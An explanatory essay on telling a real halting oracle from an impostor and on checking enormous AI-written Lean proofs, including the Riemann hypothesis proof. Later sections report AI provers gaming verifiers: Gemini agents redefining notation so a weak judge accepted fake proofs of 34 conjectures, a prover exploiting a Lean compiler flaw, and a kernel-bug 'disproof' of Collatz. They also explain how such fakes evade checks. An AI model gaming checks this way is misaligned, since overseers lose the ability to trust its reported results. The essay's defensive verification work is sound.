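This impostor is easy to catch. A tester can ask about a program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and stops. It clearly halts, but no computer could run it to the end, so the box wrongly prints "never halts". A more careful seller would make the box also search for short proofs that the program halts or that it doesn't, and guess "never halts" only if the run doesn't finish and the search finds no proof. There is a short proof that the counting program halts, so this box gets it right.

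If its proof system proves only true statements, the improved impostor is wrong only when it prints "never halts" for a program that stops after more than N steps and has no short proof that it stops. This default answer is also right for many hard questions, which the impostor answers without working out how the programs behave. For example, "never halts" is correct for Skelet #1, a five-state Turing machine that behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop.

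The best questions for the tester are therefore about small programs that run for a very long time and then stop. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the search for such programs into the busy beaver game. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

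In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later, Allen Brady, who had proved the maximum for four-state machines, predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum for five. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is, using the proof checker Coq. After removing redundant cases, the team had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Programs settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs.

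Suppose the impostor's limit is 10 million steps and its proof search finds nothing. It prints "never halts" for Marxen and Buntrock's machine. A tester who runs the machine for 47,176,870 steps, which takes about a twentieth of a second at a billion steps a second, sees it stop and has caught the impostor. A tester who gives up after 40 million steps has not. (A proof that skips over many steps at once could be much shorter than the run, so a good proof search might save the impostor here.)

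If the seller raises the limit to 50 million steps, five-state machines are useless as test questions. No such machine halts later than step 47,176,870, so the impostor answers correctly for all 16,679,880,978,201 of them.

The same trick would work for any n if the seller knew S(n), because a machine with n states that is still running after S(n) steps will never halt. A program that calculated S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. S(n) eventually exceeds every computable function, so even if the seller uses a computable rule to raise the limit for larger questions, the impostor will be wrong about some program.

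The tester still has to find that program, and records for six-state machines show how hard that can be. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by busy beaver researchers, the longest known run was 436 steps in 1964 and 8,690,333,381,690,951 in January 1990. Simulating the 1990 machine step by step at a billion steps a second would take about 100 days. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys found a machine that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, in which the number of twos is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody can run this machine to the end, but there is a proof that it halts, so a tester can use it against an impostor that lacks the proof.

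### When the impostor has the larger budget

Suppose the tester can run programs for T steps and check proofs of up to L symbols, while the box can run programs for longer and search every proof of up to L symbols. If the tester can find out whether a program stops by running it or checking a proof, the box can too. The box's answers about other programs may be wrong, but the tester can't show this by running programs or checking proofs within those limits.

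The seller needs a big advantage for this, because searching every possible proof takes exponentially more work than checking one. With 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of just 20 symbols. But the seller needs nothing beyond ordinary computing. Finney (2005), in *Re*, a reply on an email list, makes a similar point about P and NP. If P equalled NP and the visitors had a fast method for NP problems, their box could answer every question whose answer people can efficiently check. Finney finds this much easier to believe than a true oracle, and adds that a box that solves every problem it is given is probably worth the money even if it is a fake.

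A tester with very little computing power can still expose this impostor by reasoning about it. Let A be a program that searches all proofs of up to M symbols for a proof that A itself halts. A loops forever if it finds one and halts if it doesn't.

If such a proof existed, A would find it and loop, making the proof's conclusion false. So if the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists and A eventually stops. The tester sets M to 10¹⁰⁰, far beyond anything the box could search. The box runs out of time without finding a proof and prints "never halts", which the tester knows is wrong without having run anything.

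The seller can respond by giving the box an extra axiom stating that the old ones prove only truths. The box can then follow the tester's argument and prove that A halts. But the tester can write a new version of A that searches proofs from the larger set. So the outcome depends on who will trust the stronger axioms as well as on who has more computing time. The tester's evidence convinces only people who accept the argument, because nobody will ever see A stop.

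### Questions that nobody can grade

On some questions, neither side knows the answer. One six-state machine, Antihydra, has a simple description that Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give in full. After a few steps, its tape encodes two numbers, a = 0 and b = 4, and from then on it repeats two rules:

- If b is even, add 2 to a and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
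- If b is odd, subtract 1 from a and replace b with (3b + 3)/2. If a is already 0, halt instead.

The pairs begin (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56). If odd and even values of b came up like fair coin tosses, a would grow by an average of ½ per step. Once a had reached 100, the chance that it would ever fall far enough for the machine to halt would be less than one in 10²¹. But b follows a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that the machine runs for ever. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a similar rule.

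In August 2026, 1,094 six-state machines were still undecided. Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system to find exact rules of this kind for eleven of them that had no published analysis, and to prove in Lean that the rules are correct. The rules give mathematicians a clearer question, but the system did not establish whether any of the eleven halts, so the work adds no new answers for testing a box.

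A true oracle would probably print "never halts" for Antihydra. The impostor would print the same by default, so that answer would not help an observer tell them apart.

The standard axioms of set theory can't settle some questions. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in these axioms and halts if it finds one. If they are consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove that it never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a similar 372-state machine for basic arithmetic, found in February 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that any fixed axioms can settle only finitely many busy beaver numbers.

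Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asks what someone should conclude if a box reports that such a search will never find a contradiction, this time in set theory with a very strong extra axiom. They might become more confident in the axiom or, if they already trusted it, in the box. They might also learn nothing. This last conclusion seems right for anyone who suspects the box is a time-limited impostor, which would print the same answer whether or not the axiom was sound. The answer is informative only if the tester already has other reasons to trust the box, or if the likely alternative is a box that would have answered incorrectly.

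### Asking for a halting time

So far, the box has printed only "halts" or "never halts". A tester can expose a false "never halts" by running the program until it stops, however long that takes. A false "halts" is harder to expose, because the program keeps running and the seller can always say that it will stop later.

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that whenever the box prints "halts", it must also print a number of steps within which the program will stop. A false "halts" is then as easy to refute in principle as a false "never halts", because the tester can run the program for that many steps and see that it is still going. For the five-state champion, the box could print 47,176,870 or anything larger, but the tester would catch the mistake if it printed 40 million.

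Under this rule, any mistake can be refuted in a finite number of steps. Taylor extends the argument to even stronger oracles and concludes that the existence of an oracle is a meaningful hypothesis, which nobody should dismiss in advance. In practice, no tester could run a program for 2↑↑↑5 steps, a limit the argument does not account for.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, found a gap even in the idealized version. A tester can read only a finite number of digits per second, so a box has to print a large number one digit at a time. A dishonest box can print "halts" for a program that runs forever and then print digits without end. The tester never gets a complete number to test, and can never rule out that the box is honest and still printing a very long answer.

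Asking for the number of digits first doesn't help, because the box can keep printing that number forever too. A deadline doesn't help either, because an honest box would miss it for programs that run long enough.

Kosoy's example relies on the fact that the axioms of arithmetic have unintended interpretations, which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of these interpretations, a program that actually runs forever counts as halting after such a number of steps. A box that answered according to one of them would never contradict the axioms, and its halting times would be endless strings of digits. Taylor accepted the point and added a note that the argument assumes the box always returns an ordinary number. Testers can still check the weaker claim that the box behaves like a halting oracle under some interpretation of the axioms.

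### A verdict that never settles

Chow raises a problem for arguments that rely on the limits of finite tests. If a finite test can't show that a box solves the halting problem, then such a test seems unable to show that a pocket calculator multiplies, because nobody can test the calculator on every pair of numbers.

Someone can test a calculator by checking one product after another, accepting the calculator as long as every answer is right and rejecting it for good after the first wrong one. The tester is never certain, but always accepts a perfect calculator and eventually rejects a faulty one.

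In 2006, Leshem proved in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* that no computable method can correctly test a box claimed to print a particular non-computable sequence of bits, such as the answers to the halting problem, with 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that doesn't. The method must accept or reject the box after every bit. It may change its verdict any number of times, but it must eventually settle on the right one. Scientists test ordinary theories in much the same way, without ever reaching certainty.

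The proof shows that such a method could be used to work out the sequence. If the method works and the box prints the true sequence, then the method always accepts from some stage m onwards. We can then run the method without the box on every possible string of bits, and cross out each string that it rejects at stage m or later, along with all its continuations.

The true sequence survives, and no other infinite sequence does, because the method must eventually reject every other one for good. Each wrong opening therefore has no survivors after finitely many stages, because if it had survivors of every length, some infinite continuation of it would survive too. So a program could find the first bit of the true sequence by continuing until all the surviving strings agree on it, then find the second bit the same way, and so on. The program would compute a sequence that no program can compute,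 so the method can't exist.

Some fakes can still be caught despite the theorem. The time-limited impostor errs only by printing "never halts" for programs that stop, so a tester who ran all the programs for longer and longer would eventually catch it. This method fails for boxes that might wrongly print "halts", because a program that is still running might stop later.

A single question is also easier to judge than the whole list. To decide whether one program halts, an observer can guess "never halts" and switch to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right. Leshem shows that an observer can similarly decide whether a whole number hidden in noisy measurements belongs to a set such as the programs that halt. The observer averages more and more measurements, rounds the result, and eventually settles on the right answer. With the full list, new programs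 that might still halt keep arriving, so the observer may never settle on a verdict about the box.

### Whether to believe the sellers

If no test can settle the matter, a tester can still ask how confident to be. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling black boxes that answer one halting question an hour. They give Earth a free sample, which passes every test the best scientists can devise. People are ready to buy boxes, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI considers only computable hypotheses, so it gives a halting oracle a probability of zero and concludes that the sample's correct answers were luck.

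The AI's method is based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors, in which simpler ones get more weight. In one form, the probability of observing a string of bits x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A program of 10 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one with 20 bits. As observations come in, programs that predicted something else drop out.

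No program behaves like a halting oracle on every question, so the mixture gives that hypothesis zero probability. Further evidence can't raise it, because updating only multiplies the probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Dai concludes that the method doesn't capture ordinary reasoning, since most people would eventually start to believe the aliens.

But the AI in the story is wrong to blame luck, because the mixture also contains lookup tables, time-limited impostors and better programs that nobody on Earth has thought of. An ordinary processor doing a billion steps a second could run each program for 3.6 trillion steps in an hour. A reasoner limited to computable hypotheses should conclude that the box is a very good ordinary computer, as Finney also suspects.

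Dai considers strengthening the reasoner's hypotheses by letting them include halting oracles, but the reasoner still gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for machines equipped with such oracles. Dai then replaces programs with descriptions in the language of set theory, but the reasoner gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* traces the difficulty to Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently strong formal system can define truth for its own statements. Whatever language the hypotheses use, they leave out a device that recognises all the truths of that language.

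Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer, in a reply to Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, is that Solomonoff induction does not assume a computable universe. Its aim is to do as well as any computable way of predicting the universe. For any computable predictor Q, there is a constant c, roughly the length in bits of a program for Q, such that for every x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × Q(x).

Suppose each predictor pays a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. This is its log score, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% costs 1 bit, and a correct forecast of 99% costs about 0.014 bits. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

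penalty of M ≤ penalty of Q + c.

The bound holds for any sequence of observations, including the answers of a true halting oracle. If someone's way of reasoning fits into a program of a million bits, the mixture's total prediction loss never exceeds theirs by more than about a million bits, however many questions they ask the box. So if a person with a computable mind learns to trust the box and predicts well as a result, the mixture will learn to make similar predictions.

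This is a good answer for prediction, but a million bits is a large loss for someone who can ask only one question an hour. The mixture is also impractical as a judge, because calculating it exactly would require solving the halting problem. Computable approximations exist, but they don't always converge to the same predictions.

A rejoinder replaces the box with a sheet of paper on which the aliens have written a thousand bits. They say that these are the first thousand bits of Chaitin's Omega, which is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses choose its bits:

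Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt,

where no program is the beginning of another.

The first n bits of Omega are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. To do this, someone would run all programs in parallel and, each time a program p halted, add 2^(−|p|) to a total, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Once the total reached the value of those n bits, any program of up to n bits that was still running would never halt, because halting would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Omega. Leitsch and colleagues cite a calculation that, for one particular computer, a 3,484-bit program is enough to decide Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The first 3,484 bits of that computer's Omega would therefore settle the conjecture, but the wait would be hopelessly long.

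Omega is Martin-Löf random, so its genuine bits would pass statistical tests, but so would a page of AES output.

In the rejoinder, people quickly verify the first few bits on the sheet, then a few more over the next generations, and every one is correct. Most people would now expect the next bit to be correct too. According to the argument, Solomonoff induction would still give that a probability of 50%, because Omega has no pattern that a program could use.

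That figure is right only for a predictor that hasn't been given the sheet. For one that has, "the verified bits will match the sheet" is a simple computable rule. Suppose this rule takes 10 bits more to state than "the verified bits are coin tosses". Twenty matches in a row have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ under the coin-toss rule and 1 under the matching rule. After them, the odds in favour of the matching rule are 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, so the mixture predicts that the next bit will match too.

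The rest of the rejoinder concerns the hundreds of bits that nobody will ever verify. Each is either right or wrong, and if the aliens are honest, people who trust the whole sheet have more accurate beliefs about Omega than a reasoner that rules out oracles. Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the method only predicts observations, and that some programs in the mixture can reason about oracles. Nobody could ever settle a bet between the two sides on those bits.

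## Checking a proof too long to read

If a box prints only "halts" or "never halts", the tester can check only its answers. A prover that also supplies a proof gives the tester much more to check, but the proof may be too long for anyone to read.

Mathematicians faced this problem long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a 200-terabyte proof about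 Pythagorean triples such as 3, 4 and 5. It shows that any split of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves such a triple in at least one group.

Nobody will read the 200-terabyte proof, but a program checked every step. Hales and a large team eventually did the same for the Kepler conjecture by turning the argument into a formal proof, written in a logical language that a program can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says this took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

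### What the reader still has to trust

Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes any such pair and returns (b, a).

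Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, works out the type of this function and compares it with the statement. The result (b, a) has the type "B and A", so the kernel accepts the proof. If the function returned (a, b) instead, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. A proof with millions of steps needs many more of these checks, but they require no new insight.

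People rarely write these objects by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that build them, or an AI system. Neither has to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks the finished object. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text from Peano Lab, explains that the tactic engine proposes a proof, which the kernel then accepts or rejects.

A reader therefore has to trust the kernel and the statement, including every definition the statement uses, but not the author. This can save a lot of reading. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but a reviewer only has to read the about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the behaviour of the processor. At 50 lines a page, that is 520 pages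 instead of 130,000. This is still a lot to read, and a proof checker would not detect a wrong definition in those pages.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

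ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the theorem, every other zero has real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge's proof also covers a more general version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

In *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, Torres (2026) reports that Alpöge released only Lean code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it without a break, at ten seconds a line, would take more than five years.

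The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the next day. They followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
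- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles it without an error, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the author had added a condition that no numbers meet, the theorem would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

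The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. Since n starts at 0, the second condition excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third is needed because mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one there.

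A reader must also trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the work on it 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have tailored the definition to the proof. The same project proved known theorems about these functions, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

Other statements are much longer. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Buzzard, understanding the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. He said he had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture,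 an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for the sporadic groups, because if one of their definitions were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group that exists, and the theorem would be false. But the proof is not evidence against a mistake that narrows the range of groups the theorem has to cover.

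Sometimes the formally verified statement isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code and says that in around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so a reader could discover the gap only by comparing the code with the paper.

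### Does the code compile?

To compile a Lean file, the computer runs the tactics in it and sends the resulting proof objects to the kernel. Compiling a huge proof takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

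Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the Riemann proof on the day of its release. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day and obtained the same exported proof file.

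This rules out a faulty machine or a false report, but compiling is a weak test of a dishonest prover. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the rest of the code still compiles. The usual editor shows two blue ticks next to a theorem once Lean has accepted its proof, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the ticks appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is missing.

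Lean's display can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean show a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The company found the bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The bug was outside the kernel, so a separate check of the proof objects protects against it.

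*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a 2025 report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small Chinese model trained to write proofs, exploited such a flaw in the compiler of Lean 4.9.0. If training rewards whatever the software accepts, a model can learn to produce bad proofs that pass, so this needn't have involved any plan to deceive.

Compiling also runs the prover's code, which could delete files or tamper with the checker. Buzzard therefore ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

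### Does the code prove that statement?

A dishonest or careless author can leave out part of a proof, assume something that needs proof, or change what the words in the theorem mean.

Missing proofs and extra assumptions are easy to find. Lean treats each "sorry" as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and one command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. For the Riemann proof, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms:

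- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- When a construction treats two objects as equivalent, they become equal in the result.

Changed meanings are harder to catch. A file can redefine the symbol "+" so that "2 + 2 = 5" is true, and the kernel will rightly accept a proof of it. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, an audit by the pseudonymous Sonny, gives seven tiny files that all compile. One is honest, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one treats 1 as a prime number. Checking the list of axioms exposes two of the fakes, and running the stored proofs through the kernel again exposes a third, which had skipped the kernel. The other three use altered definitions or types and pass every kernel, so only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice them.

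AI agents found the same trick on their own. tbreak, a technology site, describes an experiment in which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 copies of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean. The conjectures ranged from easy exercises to open problems. The agents could message each other and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit.

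The automatic judge was much weaker than this warning implied. It searched each file for forbidden words, checked that the theorem's text was unchanged, and compiled the code. In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one found that it could add its own notation to a file, so that a theorem's unchanged text meant something trivially true. Other agents copied the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the judge had accepted fake proofs of the remaining 34 conjectures.

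Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, that nine of the 100 agents used the exploit readily and another five hesitated before joining in. Some of them reasoned that the warning must be a bluff, since the judge kept accepting fakes. Another 24 refused to cheat and protested, and the remaining 62 never noticed. In an extract that skybrian posted on a discussion site under the title *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, one agent warned another that it couldn't follow the new proofs because "there is no math!" The protests changed nothing during the run, because nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints.

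Lean has a tool called comparator that would have stopped the agents' fakes. A trusted person first writes a file that contains only the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then expands all notation and definitions in both this file and the prover's, and accepts the proof only if the two statements are identical. The fakes had the right text, but their statements would have differed once expanded. The tool also checks the axioms and builds the prover's code in a sandbox.

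For the Riemann proof, members of the Lean community wrote a short file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

Comparing statements with the trusted file can't catch a mistake in the file itself. If the person who wrote it misunderstood the theorem, the tool will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

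### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

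de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the error to the way the kernel handled data types nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler one. If part of the definition was never used, the rewriting dropped it, and the kernel never checked that part. Someone could put a malformed expression there and use it to prove "false", a statement from which every other statement follows.

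Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug and didn't verify a name in expressions that pick out one component of a larger object. The disproof contained an expression that the kernel never checked and that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug had been public for a week by then, and Bailey's current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier bug report.

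A second checker can catch bad proofs that the first one misses. If each passed one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would pass only one in a million. But a prover that searches for weaknesses can look for an expression that gets past both. Checkers can also share bugs. One called lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had based that part on the official code.

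It is less clear whether AI systems will attack kernels without being asked. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to, and he describes the other reported cases as publicity stunts. The DeepSeek report seems to be a counterexample, though it involved the compiler, not the kernel. Some models, such as the DeepMind agents, will cheat on formal proofs when they have an easy way to, even if explicitly told not to. A verifier can't tell in advance whether a prover will cheat, so it should check for kernel exploits anyway.

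The people who checked the Riemann proof ran it through several kernels. They first exported the proof objects to a 61.6-gigabyte file, which contains only data, so no program in it could interfere with a checker. Most of the kernels read this file, but lean4lean read the compiled modules.

| Kernel | How it differs | Result on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | the official version, written in C++ | accepted every module, and later the exported file |
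| nanoda | written independently in Rust | accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | written in Lean, close to the official design | accepted every module |
| con-leche | written in Lean and proved consistent | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | a Rust translation of con-leche | accepted |

Threads are streams of work that a computer runs at the same time. Con-leche needed about three and a half hours of computing in total, and anyone with a computer that has roughly 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat its check. A kernel still has to go through the entire proof, while the probabilistic methods of complexity theory can avoid doing so.

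Some checkers failed at first, but none rejected the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check it because they didn't support one kind of definition, which a newer version of con-leche did support. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. These were failures of completeness, which delayed the checking but gave no reason to doubt the theorem.

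*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, completed on November 21. Michael Rubinstein recompiled every module, listed the axioms and ran both the Lean kernel and nanoda, with no errors.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Adding more kernels makes a shared mistake less likely but can't rule one out. By Breitner's count, the Lean Kernel Arena website tests 36 checkers on both valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, then by speed. But such tests can include only tricks that someone has thought of.

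A stronger remedy is to prove that a kernel never accepts a false proof. Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean to have such a proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in ordinary set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to an element of the set. The statement "false" corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of "false", the empty set would have an element, which is impossible.

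This proof itself assumes that set theory is consistent, which can't be proved within set theory. Few mathematicians worry about this, since most of their work depends on the same assumption.

Lean's official kernel also checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. Someone who distrusts Claude has another reason for caution, because Claude wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof. But the official kernel and nanoda accepted the Riemann proof too, so the certification doesn't depend on con-leche alone. To pass all three checkers, a bad proof would have to exploit bugs in both the official kernel and nanoda, which different people wrote, as well as an error in the proof about con-leche or in the software that runs con-leche.

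The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program may also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would affect both programs in the same way only if both compilers had it.

Even with all these kernels, the Lean manual lists several things a verifier still has to assume: that Comparator works correctly, that the sandbox holds, that no single bug affects every kernel and, above all, that the trusted statement means what its readers think it means. None of the new kernels can check that last assumption, so statements and definitions now deserve most of a human reviewer's attention.

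Size may become a problem again. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using external kernels can't handle developments of that size. His team is working on more compact files and ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

### Whether to store the proof

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, he argues that storing proof objects is unnecessary. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a system in which "theorem" is a protected type of data. A program can create a theorem only by calling one of a few functions, each of which applies a single rule of logic. Anything of that type must have a valid proof, so the computer doesn't need to store the steps.

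Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, the proof assistant's kernel accepted a faulty proof, and so did the independent checker. He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed.

Paulson also thinks that systems with proof objects put too much into their kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. In Isabelle and its relatives, developers build such types from a few basic axioms. This is hard work, but a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction. To anyone concerned mainly with soundness, Paulson recommends two of these relatives, HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

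Events soon weakened Paulson's point about independent checkers. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a specialised AI system to search Lean's kernel for more bugs. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's claim may still be literally true, because nanoda didn't discover these bugs, but anyone who had checked proofs with both kernels would have been safe from them.

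De Moura defends proof objects mainly because they separate the checker from everything the prover controls. Some people had suggested restricting the programming features that allowed the Collatz exploit. He replies that an attacker could bypass those restrictions by writing a compiled file directly or altering the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof by itself, in its own process.

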